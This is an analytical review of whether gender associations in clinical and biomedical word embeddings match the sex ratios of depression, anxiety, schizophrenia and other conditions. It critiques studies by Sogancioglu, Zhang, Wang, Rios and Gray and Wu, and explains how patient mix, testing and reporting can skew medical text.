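Martin, Neighbors and Griffith (2013), in *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women*, tested whether the sex difference in depression remains when the list of symptoms changes. They used data from the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a nationally representative US survey, and built two scales. One contained alternative symptoms thought to be typical of depressed men, and the other combined these with the traditional symptoms. Men reported more anger attacks, aggression, substance abuse and risk-taking than women.

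On the scale of male-type symptoms, 26.3% of men and 21.9% of women met the criteria for depression, a female-to-male ratio of 0.83. On the combined scale, the figures were 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women, a ratio of 1.09, and the difference was not statistically significant. Martin and colleagues concluded that the sex difference disappears when both kinds of symptoms are included.

*Beyond the Heart*, a review of depression in heart surgery patients, still cites this result as a sign that depression in men often goes unrecognised. The review adds that men are diagnosed with depression about half as often as women but die by suicide three to four times as often. These figures are weak evidence about how many men are depressed, because deaths by suicide also depend on the method people choose and whether they were drinking, and not everyone who dies by suicide was depressed.

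One reason for caution about the recount is that anger, heavy drinking and risk-taking also occur in people who are not depressed, and substance abuse is a separate diagnosis. Adding items that men report more often will raise the men's total whether or not those items measure depression. Martin and colleagues concede that researchers still need to establish which symptoms describe men's experience of depression.

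The new scales also cast a very wide net. Nearly a third of the population met the combined criteria, far above WHO's 4.6% of men and 6.9% of women, even allowing for differences in the period covered. A wider net shrinks the ratio by itself. Take the bell curves from the questionnaire scores, with women 0.27 standard deviations higher. A cut-off that 4.6% of men exceed is one that about 7.9% of women exceed, a ratio of 1.7. If the cut-off falls until 30.6% of men exceed it, about 40.6% of women do too, and the ratio is only 1.3. So a good part of the narrowing could happen without a single male-type symptom. (Real symptom scores bunch up near zero, so this is a rough guide.)

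The statistics don't prove equality either. The reported P value for the combined scale is .57, so a gap of 2.7 percentage points would be unsurprising if the true rates were equal, or if women's rate were several points higher. Oddly, the 4.4-point gap on the male-type scale has a P value of .007. Taken at face value, the two results imply that the combined scale measured the sex difference about a third as precisely, although both scales used the same survey.

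The recount shows that the size of the sex difference, and perhaps its direction, depends on how depression is defined. It doesn't show that the usual surveys are wrong about depression as psychiatrists currently define it.

### Anxiety disorders

The GBD ratio for anxiety disorders is 1.59, and WHO's figures for adults, 6.8% of women and 4.1% of men, give 1.66. WHO finds anxiety disorders more common in women throughout life. Among people aged 70 and over, 5.7% of women and 3.3% of men have one, a ratio of 1.7, so the difference doesn't shrink in old age the way it seems to for depression.

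The GBD collaborators estimate that the age-adjusted prevalence of anxiety disorders rose by 65% between 1990 and 2023, with much of the rise since 2019. Prevalence rose in both sexes, however, and the female-to-male ratio only moved from 1.64 to 1.59. The ratios for depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia were about as stable. The 2023 ratios should therefore still be a fair reference for checking embeddings learned from hospital notes written between 2001 and 2012. The stability may be partly a product of the method, though, since the collaborators estimate the whole series with the same models.

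"Anxiety" in these figures covers several disorders. WHO includes post-traumatic stress disorder, and the GBD estimates mostly follow a 2000 edition of the US psychiatric manual, the DSM, which also classed OCD as an anxiety disorder. The ratio is for the whole group and may not hold for each disorder. In a hospital note, "anxiety" can also mean a patient's nervousness before an operation, for which these surveys provide no reference figure.

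### Three entries marked "no difference"

Sogancioglu and colleagues list OCD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia as equally common in both sexes. Their source is a WHO web page on gender and women's health with a retrieval date of May 2007, fourteen years before their paper. They summarize the evidence as showing no "marked gender differences in the diagnosis rates", but use an equals sign in their table. Smaller differences could still exist, and diagnosis rates may differ from rates of illness.

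Schizophrenia is slightly more common in men. The female-to-male ratio in GBD 2023 is 0.90, and the earlier GBD editions used in the WHO report and the study by Santomà and colleagues give almost the same figure. Men also lose 26.2 more years of healthy life to schizophrenia per 100,000 people than women do (interval 17.8 to 34.9). Rounding can hide or exaggerate a difference this small. WHO's age-adjusted rates are 0.3% for both sexes, which suggests a ratio of 1, but its adult rates are 0.5% for men and 0.4% for women, which suggests a ratio of 0.8.

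These are all prevalence figures, and the sex ratio for incidence could differ. WHO reports that people with schizophrenia die on average nine years earlier than the general population. If the illness shortened men's lives more than women's, prevalence, which counts only living patients, would understate the male share of new cases. It is unclear whether new or existing cases are the better comparison for an embedding.

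For bipolar disorder, the GBD ratio is 1.08, and the excess burden in women is only 5.0 per 100,000 (interval 3.2 to 7.1). The interval excludes zero but doesn't cover every possible source of error. By the formula for diagnosed prevalence, records would show a ratio of 1.08 if the true rates were equal but 54% of ill women and 50% of ill men had a diagnosis. The GBD estimate draws partly on US insurance claims, so a difference in help-seeking this small could explain some or all of the excess. At most, the figure supports saying that bipolar disorder is about equally common in women and men, perhaps slightly more common in women.

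OCD is harder to check because the GBD study gives no separate figure for it. The ratio of 1.59 for anxiety disorders can't be used instead, since OCD would be a small part of that group and its own ratio could be quite different without changing the overall ratio much. The old WHO page is therefore the only source for the equals sign for OCD. Both medical embeddings associate OCD more with women, which Sogancioglu and colleagues count as a conflict, but that association would be accurate if good population surveys showed a modest female excess.

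### Antisocial personality disorder

Sogancioglu and colleagues list antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights, as more common in men. Their table gives no source for this, but their background section cites a press release, a mental health charity's guide and a WHO page for the claim that men are more often diagnosed with antisocial disorders.

The GBD study doesn't estimate this disorder separately either. Its figure for personality disorders is 0.67, which points in the same direction, but it combines disorders that may have quite different sex ratios. It also excludes people with another mental disorder or a substance use disorder, and many people with antisocial personality disorder misuse alcohol or drugs.

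Childhood conduct disorder is a better clue, because the DSM allows a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder only if the person showed signs of conduct disorder before age 15. In the 2023 GBD estimates, conduct disorder affects 344 per 100,000 females and 688 per 100,000 males, a female-to-male ratio of 0.50. Unless girls with conduct disorder are at least twice as likely as boys with it to develop the adult disorder, antisocial personality disorder should be more common in men. The direction of the entry is therefore probably right, but this reasoning doesn't give a precise ratio or rule out that clinicians notice aggression more readily in boys.

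### Two standards for depression

Sogancioglu and colleagues contradict themselves about mental illness because they switch between underlying and diagnosed prevalence. They judge a female lean for mental illness by underlying prevalence, since they attribute women's higher rates of diagnosis to bias. But they judge a male lean for depression by those same higher rates, citing a literature review for them in the results and describing the comparison in terms of diagnosis in the introduction.

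For sexually transmitted diseases, they accept the higher reported rates in women as real and would call a learned association with women accurate. For substance abuse, they decline to judge, because a man with that diagnosis might really have depression. The same argument would apply to depression, since it implies that some men with depression are recorded under substance abuse instead.

Either standard could be defended if applied throughout. Diagnosed prevalence suits a program that predicts which diagnosis a doctor will record, while underlying prevalence suits one meant to find people whom doctors have missed. But assuming that the underlying rates are equal in men and women requires evidence, and Sogancioglu and colleagues give no estimate of those rates. Population surveys, which don't rely on doctors' diagnoses, still find more depression in women. The recount by Martin and colleagues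 comes closest to supporting equal rates, but only because it changes the definition of depression.

The next table applies the definitions of accurate and conflicting bias to different reference figures for the same disorders.

| Reference figure | Ratio | Female lean | Male lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, usual criteria (GBD 2023) | 1.56 | Accurate | Conflicting |
| Depression, male-type symptoms only (Martin and colleagues) | 0.83 | Conflicting | Accurate |
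| Depression, both kinds of symptom (Martin and colleagues) | 1.09, not significant | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Bipolar disorder, old WHO page | No marked difference | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Bipolar disorder (GBD 2023) | 1.08 | Accurate | Conflicting |
| Schizophrenia, old WHO page | No marked difference | Conflicting | Conflicting |
| Schizophrenia (GBD 2023) | 0.90 | Conflicting | Accurate |

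For depression, a male lean is conflicting by the usual criteria and accurate by the male-type scale. If the true rates are equal, any lean is conflicting. For bipolar disorder, replacing the old page with the newest estimate turns a female lean from conflicting to accurate, though the difference in rates is only 8%. For schizophrenia, a female lean is conflicting on both figures, but the error is worse on the newer one, because the embedding would then point to the wrong sex rather than to a difference that doesn't exist.

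### How firm each figure is

Breast cancer has by far the most reliable reference figure. Its exact sex ratio is uncertain, but no plausible error in diagnosis or counting could make the disease more common in men than in women.

Surveys find that depression and anxiety disorders are both much more common in women. This result doesn't depend on who goes to the doctor, but it may change with what people tell interviewers and which symptoms the official criteria include. Changing the symptom list for depression removed the clear difference between the sexes, and the same might be true of anxiety. Researchers can safely judge a learned association for either condition if they state that the judgment is based on the usual criteria.

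Schizophrenia ranks fourth. Its sex ratio has barely changed between GBD editions, but the male excess is only about a tenth, and the estimates draw partly on data from patients already in care.

The evidence for a sex difference in antisocial personality disorder is only indirect, but it is stronger than the evidence for one in bipolar disorder. A twofold difference in conduct disorder is much harder to explain away than an 8% difference that may come from insurance claims.

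OCD is last. An undated claim on a web page from 2007 or earlier is too little to call any embedding wrong.

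## Do clinical embeddings agree with the literature?

Clinical embeddings agree with the literature only partly. Embeddings trained on medical text can separate men's diseases from women's when nearly all the patients are of one sex, as with prostate and ovarian cancer. They do worse when a disease is only moderately more common in one sex. Researchers have examined depression most closely, and both of the main clinical embeddings associate it more with men, contrary to the evidence.

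Some researchers scored a few conditions and compared each score with the literature. Others scored dozens or hundreds of disease terms and checked whether the scores matched the literature overall. These studies were published between 2020 and 2025 and mostly tested models released between 2013 and 2022, so their results describe those models rather than the chatbots of 2026.

### Depression in four embeddings

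Sogancioglu and colleagues measured gender bias in BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT for terms describing mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. BioWordVec had the higher average Direct Bias in all three categories, but those averages don't show whether the bias is toward men or women. The comparison with the literature uses five individual disorders: depression, OCD, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and antisocial personality disorder.

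"Depression" scored −0.11 in Clinical-BERT and −0.01 in BioWordVec, where a negative score means a male lean. Both scores conflict with the usual reference figures, which show depression is more common in women. Sogancioglu and colleagues list OCD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia as equally common in both sexes, so any lean on these three is a conflict, including the female lean for OCD in both embeddings. An embedding could therefore be accurate on at most two of the five disorders, and both embeddings were wrong about one of those two, depression.

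Sogancioglu and colleagues also call the associations for anxiety and breast cancer accurate, but they report no score for either, so a reader can't tell whether the female association is strong or barely above zero. The missing breast cancer score is unfortunate because that condition has the firmest reference figure of all those tested.

Some scores are too small to mean anything. In BioWordVec's 200 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.07, so nearly nine in ten random vectors would score further from zero than "depression" does. In Clinical-BERT's 768 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.036, which puts its score of −0.11 for "depression" about three standard deviations from zero. This is only a rough guide, but only the Clinical-BERT score looks like a real gender association.

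Sogancioglu and Kaya scored a list of depression words instead of a single word, and added two general embeddings to the comparison. They took the list from an earlier study that extracted symptoms from clinical notes. The table shows their results beside the single-word scores. The last column gives the average Direct Bias that random vectors with the same number of dimensions would have.

| Embedding | The word "depression" | List of depression words | Random vectors |
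|---|---|---|---|
| BioWordVec | −0.01 (male) | 0.09, male | 0.056 |
| Clinical-BERT | −0.11 (male) | 0.04, male | 0.029 |
| Word2vec, Google News | Not tested | 0.04, female | 0.046 |
| BERT, Wikipedia and books | Not tested | 0.02, female | 0.029 |

The results agree on direction but not on size. Clinical-BERT has a much stronger lean than BioWordVec for the single word "depression", but the reverse is true for the word list. The list includes words such as "depressed" and "anxiety", which must account for most of BioWordVec's score, since "depression" itself contributes almost nothing.

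The general embeddings lean female, as the literature does, but the evidence for this lean is weak because their scores are no larger than random vectors would produce. The clinical embeddings lean male, with scores about one and a half times the random level. This is moderate evidence, since words on the same list have similar vectors and a chance lean in one word tends to appear in the others.

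Whether a model agrees with the literature may also depend on the measure. Sogancioglu and colleagues also ran a fill-in-the-blank test, and they interpreted its results for depression as leaning towards women, the opposite of the cosine result. The test is hard to dismiss as the weaker method, because Kurita and colleagues found that filling in blanks detected known associations in BERT that cosines missed. If both readings are right, the same model's gender bias for depression is conflicting by one measure and accurate by the other.

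### Filling in blanks before and after hospital notes

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger fill-in-the-blank test. They started from SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and continued its training on the MIMIC-III notes, so their model is related to Clinical-BERT but not identical to it. For eight topics, they compared the scores before and after this extra training and counted how many of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned the topic were women.

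The scores below are the female score minus the male score, so a negative number is a male lean.

| Topic | Before hospital notes | After hospital notes | Women among patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.19 | −1.86 | 35.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.15 | −1.07 | 43.7% |
| Hypertension | 0.02 | −0.84 | 44.2% |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | −0.04 | −0.72 | 48.1% |
| Heart disease | 0.13 | −0.62 | 41.3% |
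| Addiction | 0.11 | −0.54 | 42.6% |
| Mental illness | 0.25 | −0.35 | 51.6% |
| Analgesics | 0.83 | 0.18 | 43.1% |

Before training on the hospital notes, only heart disease and mental illness showed a statistically significant gender difference, and both leaned female. After training, every topic except analgesics leaned significantly male.

The clear male lean for mental illness matches neither the patients in the training data nor the surveys of depression and anxiety. Women were 51.6% of the patients with a mention of mental illness in their notes, but only about 44% of all adult patients in MIMIC-III, so a woman was about 1.35 times as likely as a man to have such a mention. No single reference figure applies, because "mental illness" pools conditions with different sex ratios and one of the templates is about schizophrenia.

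The model associates hypertension more with men, which also conflicts with the literature. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that hypertension is about equally common in men and women. In MIMIC-III, women's share of the patients with hypertension is almost exactly their share of all patients, so the ratio there is also about 1.

The order of the topics agrees with the literature better than the signs do. HIV has the largest share of men and the strongest male lean. Mental illness has the largest share of women, and only analgesics lean less towards men. Training on the notes moved every score towards men, so the zero point is again a problem when reading the signs.

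*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah, 2023) reports this result backwards. It describes the clinical model as leaning female on mental health, in contrast to general BERT, but the scores that Zhang and colleagues published show a male lean after training on the notes.

### Alcohol and substance abuse

If clinical embeddings lean male for many conditions, they should look accurate on conditions that are more common in men. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah provide a rough test. They used the same four embeddings as the earlier study of depression, but also looked at alcohol abuse, substance abuse and psychiatric disorders other than depression.

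They couldn't compute Direct Bias for the new conditions because they had no list of synonyms verified by clinicians. Instead, they inferred which gender the embedding associates with each condition by using classifiers trained to detect the condition in text without gendered words. If a classifier detects alcohol abuse more often when a test note says "he" than when the same note says "she", the difference presumably comes from the embedding.

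By this method, both clinical embeddings lean male for alcohol and substance abuse, and both general embeddings lean female. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah cite evidence that alcohol abuse is more common in men, so the clinical embeddings are accurate here and the general ones are conflicting. For depression, the general embeddings were accurate and the clinical ones were conflicting. Each pair leans the same way for depression and alcohol abuse, although the real sex difference reverses. An embedding that leans male for every disease will be accurate for all those that are more common in men, even if it has learned nothing about them.

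However, all four embeddings lean female for the mixed group of other psychiatric disorders, which includes schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anxiety disorders. That group has no clear reference figure.

All of this is based on very few notes. The test set for alcohol abuse had 210 notes, each in a male and a female version, and the one for substance abuse had 178. With the clinical embeddings, the classifiers gave the two versions different predictions in only 1% to 3% of cases, or about two to five notes per classifier. Only two of the notes that mentioned substance abuse were about women. The depression scores are better evidence because they come directly from the vectors.

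### 261 diseases against insurance records

Checking single conditions can't show whether an embedding represents diseases accurately in general. *NERO* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) makes the broadest comparison. It mainly describes a system for labelling the names of genes, drugs and diseases in biomedical text, but it also uses the sex of patients as one test of what embeddings learn from such text.

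The researchers trained a word2vec embedding on English Wikipedia, articles from 15 Elsevier journals and Reuters news stories. The training text included no hospital notes, so this is a mixed general and scientific embedding rather than a clinical one. They built a gender axis from 12 pairs of words and compared each disease's position on it with how common the disease was in men and women, using insurance records that cover about 47% of US visits to doctors between 2003 and 2011.

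The correlation across 261 diseases was 0.436 (95% confidence interval about 0.33 to 0.53), which would almost never arise by chance. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests for disease severity, drug toxicity and drug price, and gender had the highest correlation of the four.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight line explains. Here it is $0.436^2=0.19$, so the gender axis explains 19% of the variance in sex difference across diseases. For the 50 occupations that Caliskan and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.90, which means 81% of the variance was explained.

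A correlation can also be turned into a rough rate of accurate verdicts. If the scores and the real sex differences both follow bell curves centred on zero, then the chance that a disease falls on the same side in both is

$$P(\text{same side})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Even if the zero point were exactly right, an embedding with $r=0.436$ would put about 64% of diseases on the correct side, where guessing would get 50%. The corresponding figure for the occupations would be 86%. Wang and colleagues write that a disease at the female end of the axis is "much more likely to afflict women than men", and give ornithosis, an infection people catch from birds, as an example. The correlation supports a weaker claim, that such a disease is somewhat more likely to be one that affects women more often.

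The real figure for ordinary diseases may be even lower because of the word pairs that define the axis. Nine of the 12 pairs are words for people, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". The other three are the anatomical pairs "prostate" and "ovary", "penile" and "uterine", and "penis" and "uterus". These shift the axis towards the reproductive organs, so diseases of the prostate fall at the male end and diseases of the ovary at the female end because they concern those organs. The same diseases have the most extreme sex differences possible in insurance records.

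A few extreme cases can produce most of a correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 261 diseases occur in one sex only, ten in men and ten in women. If the sex difference is women's share of the patients minus men's share, these diseases score 1 or −1. Suppose the other 241 have moderate sex differences, with a standard deviation of 0.25, that are unrelated to their positions on the gender axis. If the 20 single-sex diseases lie at the correct ends of the axis, 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of the other 241, the correlation across all 261 is 0.44. This matches the published figure, although the embedding in this example holds no information about the sex differences in 241 of the diseases.

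The true number of such diseases may be smaller, and the embedding probably holds some information about the rest. But Wang and colleagues give a single correlation for all 261 diseases, which doesn't show how well the axis does on migraine or depression. They found that distances between diseases and drugs were much the same with 100, 300 or 500 dimensions. They used the same word pairs throughout, so this check doesn't show whether the choice of pairs affects the results.

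The insurance records also measure diagnosed rather than underlying prevalence.

### Mental health words in PubMed, decade by decade

Rios and colleagues used only biomedical text. They divided the titles and abstracts of 26 million PubMed articles by decade, from the 1960s to the 2010s, and trained a separate word2vec embedding for each decade. They used RIPA to score 222 words from the names of mental disorders and published the ten most male and ten most female words for each decade.

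Most of the words lean only slightly toward one gender. On the Embedding Coherence Test, the male and female rankings of the whole list had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 in every decade. The top-ten lists therefore show the extremes of a set with little gender contrast overall.

They read the lists as showing that words for addictions lean male and words for disorders of appearance lean female, in line with well-known differences between the sexes. The lists for several decades fit this reading. In the 1980s, for example, the male list includes "caffeine" and "cannabis", while the female list includes "anorexia", "bulimia" and "dysmorphic".

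The lists for the 2000s don't fit the literature. "Bulimia", "nervosa" and "binge" are the three most female words of the 1990s, but in the next decade they are among the ten most male. "Depressive" is ninth on that male list. "Separation", "coordination", "conversion" and "parasitosis" move from the male list to the female one. Real changes in research could hardly explain all these shifts in ten years.

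The pattern is clearer from a count of the words that appear in the lists of two successive decades.

| Decades compared | Words that stayed on the same side | Words that changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s and 1980s | 12 | 0 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 8 | 0 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0 | 7 |
| 2000s and 2010s | 4 | 0 |

Rios and colleagues scored lists of occupations in the same way. Six words, including "soldier", "baker" and "dentist", appear in the lists for both the 1990s and the 2000s, and all six also switch gender association between the two decades.

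An obvious possible explanation is the arbitrary sign of the gender direction. If the direction pointed towards the female words in one decade and the male words in the next, every word would appear to switch gender association at once.

A reversed sign doesn't explain everything, though. If only the 2000s were reversed, words should have changed back in the 2010s, and none of the four shared mental health words did. If the 2010s were reversed as well, their lists should match the earlier ones with the genders swapped, but "caffeine" is male in both the 1980s and the 2010s, and "factitious", "dysmorphic" and "munchausen" are female in both.

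The gender direction itself may be wrong. In the 2010s, "priest" and "fisherman" are the two most female occupations, on the same list as "nanny" and "housewife". In the 1960s, "nurse" is among the ten most male. Flipping the direction's sign would still leave "fisherman" and "housewife" on the same side, so in at least some decades the direction must have captured something besides gender.

This makes the male position of "depressive" in the 2000s poor evidence. As printed, it is a conflicting bias and seems to support the male lean in BioWordVec, which also learned mainly from PubMed. If the sign were reversed, it would be an accurate bias. The lists of extreme words for the 1970s to the 1990s and the 2010s contain no word for depression, so there is nothing to compare it with.

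### Benchmarks sorted by sex ratio

In *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, Gray and Wu (2025) of the US Food and Drug Administration instead started by collecting conditions with known sex ratios, then tested whether embeddings reflect those ratios. They wanted a model to link a condition with sex if and only if the condition's rate differs between men and women.

They compiled three lists of conditions, each with a male and a female half.

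| Benchmark | Sex ratio | Conditions in each half | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | At least 99:1 | 6 | Testicular cancer; ovarian cancer |
| G-2 | At least 3:1 | 11 | Colour blindness; osteoporosis |
| G-3 | At most 1.25:1 | 5 | Meningitis; cellulitis |

G-2 contains all the conditions in G-1 and adds five to each half, so more than half of its conditions are almost exclusive to one sex. The conditions in G-3 are about equally common in men and women, so its division into halves is arbitrary.

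To score the models, Gray and Wu used SD-WEAT, a variant of WEAT from Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*. Instead of keeping the male and female words in two fixed sets, SD-WEAT pools all 16 and draws four at random, two for each side of the comparison. It does this 100 times, computes the WEAT effect size $d$ each time, and takes the standard deviation:

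$$\text{SD-WEAT}=\operatorname{std}(d_1,d_2,\ldots,d_{100})$$

If the embedding separates the two halves of a benchmark by gender, a draw of two male words against two female words gives a large effect size, and the opposite draw gives a large one with the opposite sign. Mixed draws fall in between, so the standard deviation across draws is high. The method also works for traits with more than two groups, such as ethnicity.

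However, it dilutes the gender contrast. With eight male and eight female words in the pool, only about one draw in seven compares two male words with two female ones. In more than a third of draws, both sides have the same mix of male and female words, so any effect size must come from other differences between the words, such as the difference between "he" and "boy".

Gray and Wu tested six models. The three most relevant here are GloVe, trained on web pages; BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on PubMed abstracts; and BioGPT, a text-generating model trained on PubMed. P values are in brackets.

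| Model | G-1 (at least 99:1) | G-2 (at least 3:1) | G-3 (at most 1.25:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900 (0.006) | 0.833 (< 0.001) | 0.553 (0.441) |
| BioBERT | 0.727 (0.003) | 0.608 (< 0.001) | 0.558 (0.956) |
| BioGPT | 0.912 (< 0.001) | 0.596 (< 0.001) | 0.447 (0.012) |

GloVe, BioBERT and BioGPT all have significant scores for conditions where the sexes differ greatly. GloVe and BioBERT have no significant scores for the other conditions, which is the result Gray and Wu hoped for. BioGPT also has a significant score on G-3, so it may link sex with conditions that affect men and women about equally. The general BERT model's score on G-1 is not significant, so the extra training on PubMed seems to have helped BioBERT.

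The scores are hard to compare across models because a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a clearer association. On G-3, BioGPT's 0.447 is significant, while BioBERT's 0.558 is far from significant.

Anatomy may also explain much of the success on G-1. Its examples include prostate, testicular, ovarian and breast cancer, whose names all contain a body part that writers associate with one sex. Colour blindness and osteoporosis are better tests because their names don't, but G-2 mixes them with the conditions from G-1, so its score doesn't show how well the embeddings did on them alone.

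### A score without a direction

SD-WEAT can't distinguish accurate associations from conflicting ones, because a standard deviation stays the same when every sign is reversed. Suppose four draws give effect sizes of 1.2, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. If the embedding had every association backwards, with prostate cancer near "she" and ovarian cancer near "he", the same draws would give −1.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.79 in both cases.

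Another experiment shows the direction of BioBERT's associations, which was missing from the earlier results. Gray and Wu added 16 words for objects, such as "rock" and "bicycle", to the gender words and ran 500 draws. For each word, they averaged the effect sizes of the draws that included it. "Woman", "she" and "her" had the strongest links with the female conditions in both G-1 and G-2, so BioBERT's associations on those lists are in the right direction overall. On G-3, the most prominent word was "book", and the gender words didn't stand out.

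The method also misses any lean that all the conditions in a benchmark share, because each effect size is a difference between the benchmark's two halves and a shared lean cancels out. If every condition in G-3 leaned equally far towards men, each one would be a conflicting bias, but the effect size would be zero. BioBERT's result on G-3 therefore can't rule out the kind of general male lean that Zhang and colleagues found after training on hospital notes.

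The benchmarks also omit the range where the most disputed conditions lie. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives typical ratios of 1.5 to 2 women per man for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, which is too large a difference for G-3, which stops at 1.25, and too small for G-2, which starts at 3. By Global Burden of Disease estimates, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia would qualify for G-3, and breast cancer is already in G-1. But a model could do well on all three benchmarks and still associate depression with men.

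## Why can medical text lean a different way from epidemiology?

An embedding learns from mentions of a disease, so its gender association can differ from the disease's sex ratio whenever mentions and cases get out of step. Before a case becomes a mention, the patient has to reach a hospital or join a study, a doctor has to make the diagnosis, and someone has to write the disease's name near a word such as "she" or "he". As long as the name has only one meaning, the effects multiply:

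$$\frac{\text{female mentions}}{\text{male mentions}}=R\times\frac{N_F}{N_M}\times\frac{c_F}{c_M}\times\frac{m_F}{m_M}$$

$R$ is the female-to-male sex ratio of the disease among the people the text covers. For each sex, $N$ is the number of people covered, $c$ is the share of ill people with a diagnosis on record, and $m$ is the average number of gendered mentions per recorded case. Neither of the Sogancioglu studies of depression measured these quantities separately, so every explanation for the male lean of "depression" is still a hypothesis, though some fit the published scores much better than others.

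### Who is in the records

Women were 44% of the patients in MIMIC-III. If a disease is twice as common among the women as among the men, and staff diagnose and mention it equally often in female and male cases, the notes contain $2\times44/56$, or about 1.6, female mentions for each male one. The shortage of women shrinks the female majority but doesn't reverse it. Only a disease with a female-to-male ratio below 56/44, or 1.27, would have more male mentions than female ones. Depression, at the GBD ratio of 1.56, would still have 1.2 female mentions per male mention.

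A disorder's sex ratio could differ between intensive-care patients and the general population, since Sogancioglu and colleagues report that 70% of these patients arrived for emergency or urgent treatment. But by Zhang and colleagues' counts, women in MIMIC-III were about 1.35 times as likely as men to have mental illness mentioned in their discharge notes. The ratio therefore seems unlikely to be reversed among these patients, at least for mental illness as a whole.

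Sogancioglu and colleagues also found more diagnoses of mental disorders in men than in women, and they suggest that drug-related disorders account for much of the male total. That total is a poor guide to risk because women make up only 44% of the patients in the database. Women receive 40% to 50% of the diagnoses in most disease categories, and where their share is above 44%, the diagnosis is more frequent per woman than per man.

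Some embedding measures adjust for the ratio of women to men among patients. RIPA, in its idealised form, compares a disease's share of the words around each pronoun rather than the raw counts. If women are 44% of the patients and 44% of the pronouns refer to them, a disease with equal rates in both sexes scores zero, and a twofold difference in rates appears as a twofold difference in those shares.

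### Who takes part in research

BioWordVec was trained mainly on research abstracts, which describe the people researchers enrolled. *Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction* (Feldman, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) used software to read the numbers of male and female participants from tables in 43,135 articles. It then compared women's share of participants with their share of patients worldwide. In 7 of 11 disease categories, women were clearly under-represented in the average study.

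| Category | Women among patients | Women in the average study | Women among all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 50% | 33% | 53% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 57% | 40% | 44% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 51% | 37% | 49% |
| Mental disorders | 48% | 47% | 48% |
| Musculoskeletal disorders | 56% | 66% | 60% |

The last two columns differ because a few very large studies dominate the pooled total. The average study is the better guide for an embedding, because a study of 50 people and a study of 50,000 each contribute one abstract.

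Even so, an imbalance among participants may barely affect the text. An abstract that reports "76 men and 44 women" mentions each sex once, and an embedding doesn't weight those mentions by the numbers. Enrolment matters more when a study includes only one sex, or when the paper discusses results in one sex at length. For mental disorders, there is hardly any imbalance in enrolment, but this category mixes conditions with opposite sex ratios, so trials of depression alone could look different.

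Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, linked disease names in text to the sex of the people studied. They gathered 229,528 human transcriptome samples, which are measurements of gene activity in tissue or cells. Most public samples have no sex label, so they inferred sex from nine genes, eight of them on the Y chromosome. This method was correct for 97% of the samples whose sex they knew. For each disease term, they correlated its prominence in a study's description or abstract with the share of female samples in that study.

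More terms leaned male than female, with up to 58% leaning male after an adjustment for how common each disease is in men and women. Terms for mental health disorders leaned male as a group, and "schizophrenia" leaned markedly male. Yet 54% to 57% of all the samples appeared to be female. Both results can be true because a correlation compares studies with one another, not with an equal split. Some of the samples that appeared female may also have been male, since male cells grown in a laboratory for many generations can lose the Y chromosome.

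Valtadoros and colleagues adjust for prevalence by multiplying each score by the lower of the two sexes' prevalences divided by the higher. This shrinks the score of a disease with a large sex difference ("breast cancer" drops from 0.24 to 0.00), but multiplying by a positive fraction never changes the sign. Suppose a disease is twice as common in men, and researchers appropriately study it in samples that are two-thirds male. The adjustment would halve its male lean, but the disease would still count towards the 58%. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that disease names in research text tend to appear alongside male samples, but poor evidence of how often researchers neglect women.

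For depression in BioWordVec, the research samples differ in their gender balance. Clinical studies of mental disorders enrol women roughly in proportion, while the gene-activity studies use more male than female samples.

### Who gets tested

A doctor who doesn't order a test rarely records the disease. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examine how this affects medical prediction programs, whose developers often label untested patients as healthy. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between two groups, and "undertesting" for a lower rate in one group than in the other among patients at the same risk. Equal testing rates don't rule out undertesting. If women are at higher risk of a disease and doctors test high-risk patients more readily, an equal overall rate means doctors test women at some level of risk less often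 than men at that level.

Heart disease is a plausible example, because Chang and colleagues cite evidence of bias in how doctors evaluate women's hearts. If a heart condition were equally common in both sexes, but doctors tested 90% of the men who had it and 70% of the women, the female-to-male ratio in the records would be 0.78. An embedding trained on those records could lean male, which would match the diagnoses but not the actual prevalence.

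Unlike labels, notes can mention a condition that the patient was found not to have. Parthipan, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting inadequate postoperative pain management in depressed patients*, searched hospital notes for patients with depression and needed a separate step to catch sentences such as "anxiety was situational, currently no symptoms of depression". Static embeddings have no such step, so if nurses asked women about low mood more often than they asked men, "depression" would appear more often in women's notes even if every woman said no. How often intensive-care staff ask either sex about depression is unknown, so their questions could skew this term toward either sex.

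### What writers leave out

People seldom write down what their readers would assume. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". In a collection of about a trillion words from the web, they found "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed". They also counted mentions of crashes. Dividing their counts by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 gives roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. (The web pages cover more than one year and one country, so only the contrast matters.)

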